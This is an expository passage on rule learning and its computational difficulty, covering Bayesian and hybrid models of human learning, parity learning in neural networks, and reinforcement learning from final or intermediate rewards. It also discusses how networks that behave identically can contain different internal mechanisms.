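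Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, found signs of an even stronger preference for simplicity. They used data from an experiment with 108 logical rules. People labelled 78 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for always answering "no". When the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people also accepted other blue objects. Lake and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a Bayesian model with a grammar prior, then trained it further on people's answers. After the further training, the rules that best described the network's predictions had 2.2 fewer operations on average.

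Programs can replace logical rules. Lake and colleagues cite an earlier Bayesian model of handwritten characters as a system that learns from one or a few examples, as people do.

A learner can also acquire its prior from earlier tasks. Suppose it meets several switch panels wired by the same electrician, and thinks it equally likely that the electrician always uses three neighbouring switches or picks any three at random. If the first panel uses neighbours, the odds that the electrician always does so become 1,140 to 18 (all triples against neighbouring ones), or about 63 to 1. On the next panel, about nine random trials are enough to identify a neighbouring triple with 95 per cent confidence, instead of 15. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the learner has a prior over priors and updates both levels. It can learn the higher level quickly because each whole panel counts as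 one piece of evidence about that level. Tenenbaum's model of the number game also has two levels, but he chose the split between intervals and mathematical rules himself.

### Learning which features earn reward

In most of these experiments, people see correct answers. Song, Niv and Cai (2020), in *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing*, studied 27 people who received only rewards as feedback. On each trial, a player built an object by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three textures, and could leave any choice to the computer. One, two or three of these dimensions mattered, and each that did had one option that made reward more likely. Reward was never certain. If only colour mattered, the right colour raised the chance of reward from 20 to 80 per cent. If all three dimensions mattered, each right option added 20 percentage points.

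A player who didn't know how many dimensions mattered faced 63 possible rules. Song and colleagues compared several ways of learning the true rule. A full Bayesian learner updates the probability of every rule after each trial. A serial tester holds one rule at a time and switches to another when it earns too little reward. A value learner ignores rules and keeps a running score for each of the nine options, then adds up an object's scores to predict how good it will be.

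Uncertain rewards slow serial testing. Suppose red is the only option that matters, and a player tests "square" while the computer picks the colour. The computer picks red a third of the time, so this wrong rule still earns a reward on 40 per cent of trials. A value learner can use those trials to raise its score for red. So Song and colleagues also tried a hybrid that tests one rule at a time but favours rules made of recently rewarded options when it switches.

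The hybrid fitted people's choices best and the full Bayesian learner worst. Players told that few dimensions mattered relied more on testing rules one at a time, while those told that more mattered relied more on the values of individual options. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the hypothesis space, but size can be only part of the explanation, because there are nine possible rules when one dimension matters and 27 when either two or three do. The reward also becomes easier to divide among individual options as more dimensions matter, just as a lock is easier to open if it shows how many digits are correct than if it shows only whether they all are. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of size.

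Other experiments also found that people combine strategies. *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* (Song, Baah and colleagues, 2022) found this in a fuller version of the study. In *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies* (Farashahi and Soltani, 2021), people first learned how well the most informative single feature predicted reward, and then learned about informative combinations of features. Starting with single features gives people less to learn, but they may miss a rule like parity.

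People can also exploit how a reward is put together. *Learning latent structure* (Gershman and Niv, 2010) describes an experiment in which people made one choice with each hand. When the reward was the sum of a contribution from each hand, people learned separate values for each hand's choices. With ten options per hand, that would mean learning 20 values instead of one for each of the 100 possible pairs.

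### Do people approximate Bayesian inference?

Bayes' rule requires summing over every candidate, which a computer can do for 63 rules but not for most grammars. Gershman and Niv acknowledge that the exact calculation is intractable in most cases when a learner has to infer the structure of a task. They say a learner can instead approximate the posterior with a small number of rules, sampled with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives them.

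A learner can draw such samples without listing all the rules. It starts with any rule and proposes a small random change, such as replacing one feature with another. It then scores both versions by multiplying prior by likelihood. If the new version scores higher, the learner adopts it. Otherwise, the learner adopts it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, so a version that scores half as high is adopted with probability 1/2. Dividing both scores by the total over all rules would not change this ratio, so the learner doesn't need to compute that total. If the learner keeps repeating these steps, it will in the long run hold each rule for a share of the time equal to the rule's posterior probability, as long as each change is as likely as its reverse and the changes can eventually lead to every rule. This may take a very large number of steps, especially if partly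 correct rules score no better than wrong ones.

If each person held a single rule sampled from the posterior, each would look like a serial tester, but the average over many people would match the Bayesian prediction. Group averages therefore can't show that individuals weigh many rules at once. Individual ratings are better evidence. Tenenbaum reports that after seeing the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, all his participants gave similar, gradually declining ratings, which is hard to explain if each person had only one interval in mind.

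Griffiths and colleagues (2024) also defend Bayesian models, arguing that they and neural networks describe different levels. The Bayesian model describes the problem and its ideal solution, and the network describes a process that might carry out that solution, so people can follow the Bayesian pattern without calculating a posterior. But a Bayesian model still has to predict what people do, and Tenenbaum's model has fit larger datasets less well than it fit his own experiment. Lake and colleagues tested it on 51 sets of numbers and found a correlation of 0.66 with people's answers, which means it accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation.

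Their examples suggest where the Bayesian model goes wrong. After 66 and 78, it gives "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. That ratio is about what the size principle implies, since there are 50 even numbers and 16 multiples of six, and (50/16)^2 is about 10. People leaned towards even numbers much more than the model did. After 8, 80 and 48, they also accepted other numbers in the eighties, which neither the Bayesian model nor the hybrid network predicted.

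When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior probability for every rule, the correlation rose only to 0.67, so a better prior over the same rules wouldn't be enough. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they also let each rule favour some of its numbers over others, and their hybrid network reached 0.81. Much of the error therefore seems to come from assuming that each rule makes all its numbers equally likely, or from rules missing from the model.

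People can also look irrational because researchers compare them with the wrong ideal. In *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, Acuña and Schrater (2010) note that an ideal player who already knows how a task generates rewards has an easier problem than a person who must find out. They had people choose between options with uncertain payoffs and learn for themselves how the payoffs were arranged. People were close to optimal compared with an ideal learner facing the same uncertainty, and many choices that earlier studies had called mistakes were sensible.

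### Giving a neural network a Bayesian prior

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to combine the Bayesian model's ability to learn from few examples with a network's speed and flexibility. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used a grammar that favours short definitions to generate thousands of these languages as practice tasks.

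In each round of practice, the researchers copied the network, trained the copy on strings from one language and tested it on new strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. This is meta-learning, in which a system learns from many tasks how to learn new ones. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) had shown that the method can be understood as estimating the prior in a hierarchical Bayesian model.

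On 56 languages it hadn't practised, the network did nearly as well as a Bayesian learner built by Yang and Piantadosi. An ordinary network with the same design needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner. The practised network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. The practised network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, a task too large for the Bayesian learner. Its overall predictions were only slightly better than an ordinary network's, but it handled repeated structures better, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

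Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute that the network acquired a prior. They argue that practice gave it a good starting point, but that nothing in the later training favours simple languages. When they trained it for longer on a new language, its predictions for unseen strings got worse, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of strings. A Bayesian learner normally resists this overfitting because its prior applies however long it computes.

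They also objected to the original test, which checked only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network passed the original test perfectly, but it could match the number of Bs only up to 38. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had found the actual rule, which works for any number. Training let the network go well beyond its examples, but it had learned an approximate way of counting instead of the rule.

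Goodale and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that practising on a single formal language could help a network as much as practising on 5,000, provided that the language encouraged it to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. One language can't convey how probable thousands of others are, so the benefit can't depend on the network having absorbed the grammar's prior. It can come from reusable internal structure, such as a counter that makes any later rule involving counting easier to learn.

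## Why can a learner fail when the feedback is sufficient?

A learner can have enough examples to identify a rule and still not find it, because the search takes too much computation. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a light that is on when an odd number of ten particular switches are up. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten. Each random trial eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, as on the smaller panel, so 49 trials identify the rule with 95 per cent confidence. But a computer that checks a million candidates per second against those trials may need 200 days to find it. With 20 relevant switches out of 200, 95 trials are enough, but the same search could take 50 trillion years.

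### No credit for a nearly right answer

In most searches, a learner doesn't have to try every candidate, because a partly right answer scores better than a wrong one and can be improved piece by piece. A parity rule doesn't allow this, because an incomplete set of the relevant switches is no help in predicting the outcome. A learner that swaps one switch at a time is therefore right 50 per cent of the time until a swap completes the set.

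Neural networks don't have to commit to a set of switches, because they usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. The gradient contains a signal about which switches are relevant, but it is extremely faint. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a single artificial neuron that starts with equal weight on every switch, so that it is active when more switches are up than down. The gradient for a relevant switch depends on how well the neuron's activity matches the parity of the other nine relevant switches. For an idle switch, it depends on how well the activity matches the parity of eleven switches, the ten relevant ones and the idle switch itself.

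With 101 switches, an odd number that rules out ties, the first gradient is about 1 in 20 million and the second is about 1 in 200 million. The learner must average over more than 100 trillion trials to tell relevant switches from idle ones by this difference. In a smaller sample, chance variation hides it.

Other methods that rely on averages have the same problem. Michael Kearns analysed them with his statistical-query model, published in full in 1998. A statistical-query learner picks a function of the switches and the light and receives its average value, accurate to within a tolerance τ, but never uses individual examples. In 1994 Blum and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of queries needed to learn parities, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches the reasoning.

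The light counts as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. In each query, the learner asks how strongly the light correlates with some function g of the switches. Different parity rules are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² rules can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with g. If the true rule is not among them, "zero" is an acceptable reply, and it eliminates only those rules.

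With a tolerance of 0.01, each query tests at most 10,000 of the 17 trillion candidate rules, so the learner may need 1.7 billion queries. A finer tolerance lets each query test more rules, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the learner saves little. For n switches of which k matter, Barak and colleagues give a bound on the order of n^k queries at a constant noise level, although about k log n examples contain enough information. The bound applies to gradient descent on any network if the gradients contain that much noise.

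### Solving for the switches

A learner that uses each example separately can avoid this search. Suppose each switch has an unknown number, which is 1 if the switch matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each trial gives an equation in which the unknowns for the switches that were up add to an odd number if the light was on and an even number if it was off. Solving for 100 unknowns requires 100 independent equations, and 105 random trials provide them about 97 per cent of the time. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others and then repeats. For 100 switches this takes roughly a million simple steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

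This method doesn't use the fact that only ten switches matter. It searches all 2^100 parity rules, about 70 quadrillion times as many as the ten-switch rules, but needs only 56 more trials. The larger space is much easier to search because its rules have a structure that the method can exploit. The difficulty of learning parity therefore depends on both the learner and the space it searches, so we can't predict it by counting candidates.

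Gaussian elimination works only if every equation is true, because one false equation can spoil the whole solution. If the light is wrong on a quarter of trials, the chance that 105 trials are all correct is about 1 in 13 trillion. Random errors do much less harm to averages, because they only weaken a correlation. Learning parity with noise seems to be hard for every method. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that every known algorithm for learning a noisy parity of k out of n switches takes time n raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this difficulty, but it is a conjecture, whereas the statistical-query bound is a theorem.

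### Gradient training on parities

Barak and colleagues trained neural networks on panels of 10, 20 and 30 switches, of which two, three or four mattered. They tried 15 network configurations, several ways of setting the starting weights, and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, the number of switches, with an exponent proportional to k, the number that mattered. This is close to the statistical-query limit, even though nothing in the networks favoured rules with few switches. The exponent was higher on larger panels.

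Typically the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, although some would have if the network had been guessing blindly until it got lucky. Training time depended mainly on the starting weights, and runs that shared them took similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas it would have kept speeding up a random search by allowing more guesses at once.

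Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified network. With ten groups of switches, for example, each containing one relevant switch, the network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. The average gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other nine relevant weights. If all ten weights are 0.1, this product is one billionth, and if they are all 0.9, it is about 0.39. Each doubling of the weights takes 1/256 as long as the previous one. The network therefore makes progress throughout the plateau, but its predictions stay close to chance until the relevant weights outweigh the idle ones.

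The same team found signs of this hidden progress in ordinary networks by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The networks could also learn by training repeatedly on a limited set of examples. They first memorised the examples and only much later began to predict new ones correctly, a delay called grokking.

Later work has mostly confirmed that parity is about as hard for networks as these results suggest. Kou and colleagues (2024) matched the statistical-query bound with a form of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that standard networks of limited width and depth need at least on the order of n^(k−1) steps. Researchers have proved this under specific assumptions, such as noisy gradients. For ten switches out of 100, the conjectured minimum is on the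 order of 10^18 steps.

### Writing out partial results

Parity becomes much easier to learn with feedback on intermediate results. Suppose the light's controller also displays a running parity, first for two of the relevant switches, then for three, and so on up to ten. The learner can find the first two by testing 4,950 pairs. Each later step adds one switch, so finding the third takes at most 98 tests, the fourth 97, and so on. In total, the learner tests at most 5,706 candidates instead of 17 trillion, and averages are enough to test each one.

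In 2022, Wies and colleagues proved that a model trained on written-out intermediate steps can learn some problems in polynomial time that would otherwise take exponential time. Kim and Suzuki later showed that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models, can learn a parity in a single update if it trains on correct partial results.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended this to learning from reward. Its transformer combines the relevant switches in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one answer is left. With a process reward for each stage, the model learns all the stages in one update. The reward compares each result with the correct result for whatever the model wrote at the stage before, so the model can learn later stages even while it gets earlier ones wrong.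 When the model instead generates its own steps and compares them with one fixed worked solution, it learns the stages in order, one update per stage. With eight relevant switches, there are three stages, so learning takes three updates.

When only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient hardly depends on which parity is correct. Lyu and colleagues showed that the gradient's variance across the possible parities is at most a constant divided by the number of parities, which is about 10^30 for 100 switches. Their positive result, however, is for a transformer with considerable built-in help. Each stage can use only the results of the stage before, so the overall plan is built in and training has to find only which items to combine.

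Seeing intermediate steps can reduce the computation a learner needs far more than it reduces the number of examples. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a simple text generator that chooses each binary symbol at random, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the last d symbols. When the generator runs for d² steps, a learner that sees only the final symbols needs about d²/ε examples, where ε is the acceptable error, while a learner that sees every step needs at most about d/ε. For d = 100, the difference is a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that sees every step can also finish in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method can learn from final symbols alone if learning parity with noise is as hard as researchers believe.

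### Finding the steps from the final answer

Developers often don't have feedback on intermediate steps. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) ask when a model can learn the right steps from a reward for the final answer alone. Their model already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. Training makes a choice more likely if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that don't. They call the ratio of these two success rates the task-advantage ratio.

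In the parity example, a model goes through the switches in turn and decides whether to include each one. If there are 20 switches and the model starts by deciding at random, making the right decision about one switch helps only when the other 19 decisions are also right, which happens once in 524,288 attempts on average. Otherwise, the final answer is right half the time regardless of that decision. The task-advantage ratio is therefore 1 + 1/524,288, and each additional switch halves the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1.

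The situation is very different if every wrong step reduces the chance of success. If each mistake halves that chance, the right choice at any step has a task-advantage ratio of at least 2, however many steps there are. Barzilai and colleagues proved that the number of updates needed then grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. They argue that ordinary reasoning problems usually work this way, since language models often recover from a mistake but are less likely to succeed after one. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't measure how large the advantage is in real models.

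A model can also settle on the wrong steps because they sometimes earn a reward. In another of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward, and writing 2, 2 earns it only when the prompt is 1. Let p be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step. If it writes a 1 first, it succeeds with probability p. If it writes a 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The two probabilities are equal when p = 1/3. A model that begins training with p below 1/3 learns to write 2, 2 and ends up succeeding half the time, even though it could represent the perfect policy.

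Rubin and Ringel (2026) ask in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* how common such traps are in tasks that apply one operation repeatedly. The model reads a sequence of symbols, writes one symbol after each, and is rewarded only if the last symbol it writes is the correct product of the sequence. If there are only two symbols and the operation is addition modulo 2, the product is the sequence's parity. Every input matters, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant ones, but it does have to discover that keeping a running result is useful.

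Rubin and Ringel used methods from the physics of spin glasses, disordered magnets whose many interacting parts can get stuck in poor arrangements. They treated each entry in the model's decision table as one magnetic spin and the reward as negative energy. They proved that changing one entry at a time can turn any deterministic policy into a perfect one without ever reducing the reward. The proof assumes that the inputs are random and independent, that each step has its own table, and that the model receives only the current input and the last symbol it wrote.

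A learner can fail even when there is a path to the solution along which the reward never falls. For a parity of 20 inputs, the paper's formula implies that only about one deterministic policy in 15,000 has a success rate other than 50 per cent, so a learner has to cross a very large region where the success rate doesn't change. A random search that accepted changes even when they had no effect on the reward solved the tasks, but standard reward training often stalled, even with exact gradients. Randomly resetting 2 per cent of the table entries every ten updates often helped, as did a strong entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its choices random.

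Rubin and Ringel found real traps when they relaxed the conditions. If every step had to use the same table, most runs could get stuck failing on only a few particular inputs. Correlation between successive inputs led to much worse traps, but in only about 12 per cent of runs.

The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch, using a curriculum and a reward only for the last symbol. With a weak or moderate entropy bonus, none learned sequences of more than two symbols. With a strong bonus, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5 and three of eight on a less regular operation reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on sequences of eight. Some went on to sequences of 18 or 20 symbols. The strong bonus was 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel warn that it would probably damage a pretrained model. The result shows that a network can discover a step-by-step method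 from final rewards alone, but only on a small task with carefully chosen training.

### Curricula that the learner builds

A learner can reduce the amount of searching it must do by choosing its own problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that repeatedly tests the current model on many problems and trains a new model on the ones the current model gets wrong. The method then combines the models' answers by vote. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the target error rate shrinks.

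Suppose the starting model produces a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, and the goal is 99 per cent accuracy. Without a curriculum, the learner needs about 1,000 attempts on every training problem, and the number of problems grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate (here 0.01). The total number of attempts is therefore proportional to 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. With the curriculum, the learner needs about 1,000 attempts only on problems that earlier models can't solve, and the total falls to about 4,700, apart from constants and further logarithmic factors. This holds however hard the problems are, as long as the starting model solves each one occasionally.

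*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang et al., 2026) weakens that requirement by letting the learner break long problems into short ones. It considers computations, such as keeping a running total, in which the current state contains everything needed for the next step. A model that can carry out ten steps correctly half the time would get through 200 steps about once in a million attempts. If it learns to do ten-step blocks reliably and then chains them together, the number of attempts needed to get started grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, here 20, instead of doubling with each block.

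Errors accumulate when blocks are chained, so each block has to be very accurate. If each of 20 blocks fails 1 per cent of the time, the whole computation can fail up to 20 per cent of the time. The method therefore uses voting to improve the short-range models before joining them. It also requires a checker that can evaluate the result after any number of steps, so the learner can get feedback on intermediate results on request, which is much more informative than one verdict on the final answer. The theorem covers only deterministic tasks.

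In *Verification with Transfer*, Yueksel (2026) calculates how much information from easier tasks can reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Each well-chosen bit halves the number of possible answers, so for the lock with a 20-digit binary code, ten bits reduce the maximum number of attempts from 1,048,575 to 1,023. But the learner must be able to use those bits. In an experiment with a fixed amount of training, a small transformer used all the information it received when the hidden problem had five dimensions and none of it when the problem had 11.

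### Searching through programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that applies to any problem whose answers a computer can check. It tries all programs in parallel but gives more time to short ones. In round i, it runs each program of length L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps. Each extra bit halves a program's share of the time, just as it halves the program's prior weight in universal induction. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, Levin search is computable, because it limits how long each program runs in each round.

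If a program of L bits finds and checks the answer in t steps, Levin search finds an answer within about 4 × 2^L × t steps. This limit doubles with each extra bit of program length. For a program that runs for 1,000 steps, it is about 4 billion steps if the program is 20 bits long and about 4 × 10^15 if it is 40 bits long. For a fixed program, the factor 2^L stays the same as the problem grows, so in theory the search is never more than a constant factor slower than the fastest program, though that constant can be enormous.

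On the panel of 100 switches, a program that lists the ten relevant switches needs about 44 bits for the list alone, so Levin search does no better than trying all 17 trillion sets. A program for Gaussian elimination would run much faster, but it might take 300 bits in a simple programming language, and 2^300 is about 10^90. If the language had an instruction for solving simultaneous equations, the same program might take only 20 bits. The search would need at most about 4 trillion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second could finish in under two hours.

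## Which structure is learned when several earn the same reward?

A search guided by reward can succeed without showing which mechanism it has found. On the panel of 20 switches, the running count and the tree of comparisons both give the right answer on every trial, so a network that has mastered the panel might contain either one or something else.

Feedback can't decide between two implementations that give the same answer to every input in training. Reward depends on behaviour, because whoever gives it sees the learner's answer but not the mechanism that produced it, so both implementations receive the same feedback. In Bayesian terms, both make that feedback equally likely, so no amount of training changes the odds between them. If a learner reliably ends up with one of the two, the reason must be its inductive bias, which includes where its search starts and how it proceeds.

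Two networks with identical outputs receive the same verdicts, even when they are trained by gradient descent. They can still change in different ways when they next make a mistake, because this training method computes each update from the current weights.

### Agreement everywhere and agreement in training

No test of the panel can distinguish the count from the tree. Other pairs of mechanisms agree only on the inputs included in training. Suppose the three relevant switches are never all up during training. The rules "an odd number are up" and "exactly one is up" then both earn full reward, although they differ on the 131,072 arrangements in which all three are up. Testing any one of those arrangements would tell the rules apart.

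The no-free-lunch argument applies to such tests too. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if a learner randomly draws rules that fit the data until one also passes a separate test, the learner still does no better than chance on all other inputs.

### A reward that is flat across all perfect policies

Many tasks accept several answers, so learners that always succeed can still behave differently. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) gives the example of a base model that chooses among five answers with probabilities of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25 per cent. Only the first three answers are valid, so the model succeeds half the time. A policy would succeed every time if it always gave the first answer, kept the base model's proportions among the valid answers (20, 44 and 36 per cent), or used any other mixture of the three. All these policies earn the same average reward,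 so maximising reward alone gives no basis for choosing among them.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The learner then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy‖base model),

where KL is the same divergence as in the PAC-Bayes bound and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the divergence is 2.30 for the policy that always gives the first answer and 0.69 for the one that keeps the proportions. With β = 0.1, they score 0.77 and 0.93. Dymetman proves that keeping the proportions always gives the smallest penalty of any perfect policy, so the base model's preferences break the tie.

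The tie-break is unreliable when β is small and the network can't reach the ideal policy. Dymetman compares a policy that is valid 93 per cent of the time and almost keeps the proportions with one that is valid 98 per cent of the time but gives the third answer 88 per cent of the time. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06, so the learner loses most of its variety for a small gain in accuracy. Because the penalty depends only on output probabilities, it can determine which behaviour the learner adopts, but not which of several mechanisms produces it.

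### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks let researchers compare mechanisms directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so the researchers could check a network's answer to every one.

Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle. Earlier work had found an algorithm that adds the angles of the two numbers, just as adding three hours to 10 o'clock gives 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock and described a second algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their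 midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was right 33 per cent of the time when the researchers restricted it to one circle and 91 per cent of the time with three.

The network's design influenced which algorithm it learned. The networks were transformers, which use attention to set how much each part of the input affects the others. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where it is fixed and uniform, to 1, where it works normally. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, and the change came at a higher strength in wider networks. Networks of both kinds reached 100 per cent accuracy on test questions, so neither algorithm had an advantage in accuracy.

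Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They studied whole groups of neurons in hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues published. The signals reaching the neurons formed a flat disc in the supposed Clock network, as they did in the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of their variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which combines several clues about a number until only one number fits them all.

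Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a mechanism. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the two inputs had almost identical effects on the output in their Pizza network, but not in their Clock network. Two networks can differ in this way and still follow the same overall plan. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, common network designs share a bias towards one plan, but the task doesn't require the disc. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut shape and solved the same problem.

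### Many explanations for one small network

Looking inside a network may not show which mechanism it contains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is parity for two switches. They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in each one as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

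In a stricter test, researchers propose an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate results. They replace those neurons' activity with their activity on a different input, then check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

Larger networks had more interpretations. Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 adequate sub-networks.

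These numbers partly reflect how permissive the tests are. A sub-network may work in isolation even if the complete network hardly relies on it, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also justify leaving out the other parts. For now, a researcher who finds one convincing explanation of a network can't assume it is the only one.

### Identical pictures with different insides

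Implementations that behave alike can respond differently when modified. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the image shows everything the network does. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed from, with no fixed target. The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to copy the skull, and the two images looked identical.

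In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork with no clear symmetry until its final layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, the skull winked or its mouth changed height. The same kind of change in the trained network distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured and entangled, and argue that such structure makes a network harder to adapt to new tasks.

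The cause of the difference is unclear. The picture was whatever the evolved network drew, so it probably suited that network. The evolved network had also grown over many generations as people chose among earlier images. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have fractured structure too. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials but was wrong every time about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. That would fit a model with separate addition mechanisms for different objects, but a few wrong answers can have many other causes.

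### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A new task can distinguish between mechanisms that make the same predictions in training but different ones elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. A model could predict this accurately by calculating gravitational forces, as Newton did, or by continuing the curve of the orbit, as Kepler's ellipses allow.

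The researchers then trained the model to give the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the search found Newton's law every time.

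Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained models to predict the next move, and the models' top choice was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves had never required it to distinguish those boards. Sparse feedback doesn't explain these failures, since the models were given the right answer at every step.

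In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that a different bias can lead to a different mechanism. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, they could use a linear formula to read the size and shape of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, but could read the forces less accurately. With two positions, they could read the forces almost perfectly, but the ellipse less accurately.

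The model that saw 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so choosing the most accurate model would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. The researchers obtained the Newtonian model by restricting its memory, and they chose that restriction because they already knew that two successive positions determine the next. Even when the forces can be read from a model's activity, the model may not use them to make its predictions.

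### When competence requires a model of the world

Success on one task may not show which mechanism an agent has learned, but success on many tasks narrows the possibilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough varied goals must encode a model of how its environment works. They define a world model as estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation.

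The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 30 per cent of the time. The agent must choose between opening it at most k times in 100 pushes and opening it more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If k is 20, the second goal is much more likely to succeed, and if k is 40, the first is. A competent agent therefore switches from the second goal to the first at about k = 30, so an observer who sees only its choices can infer the 30 per cent probability.

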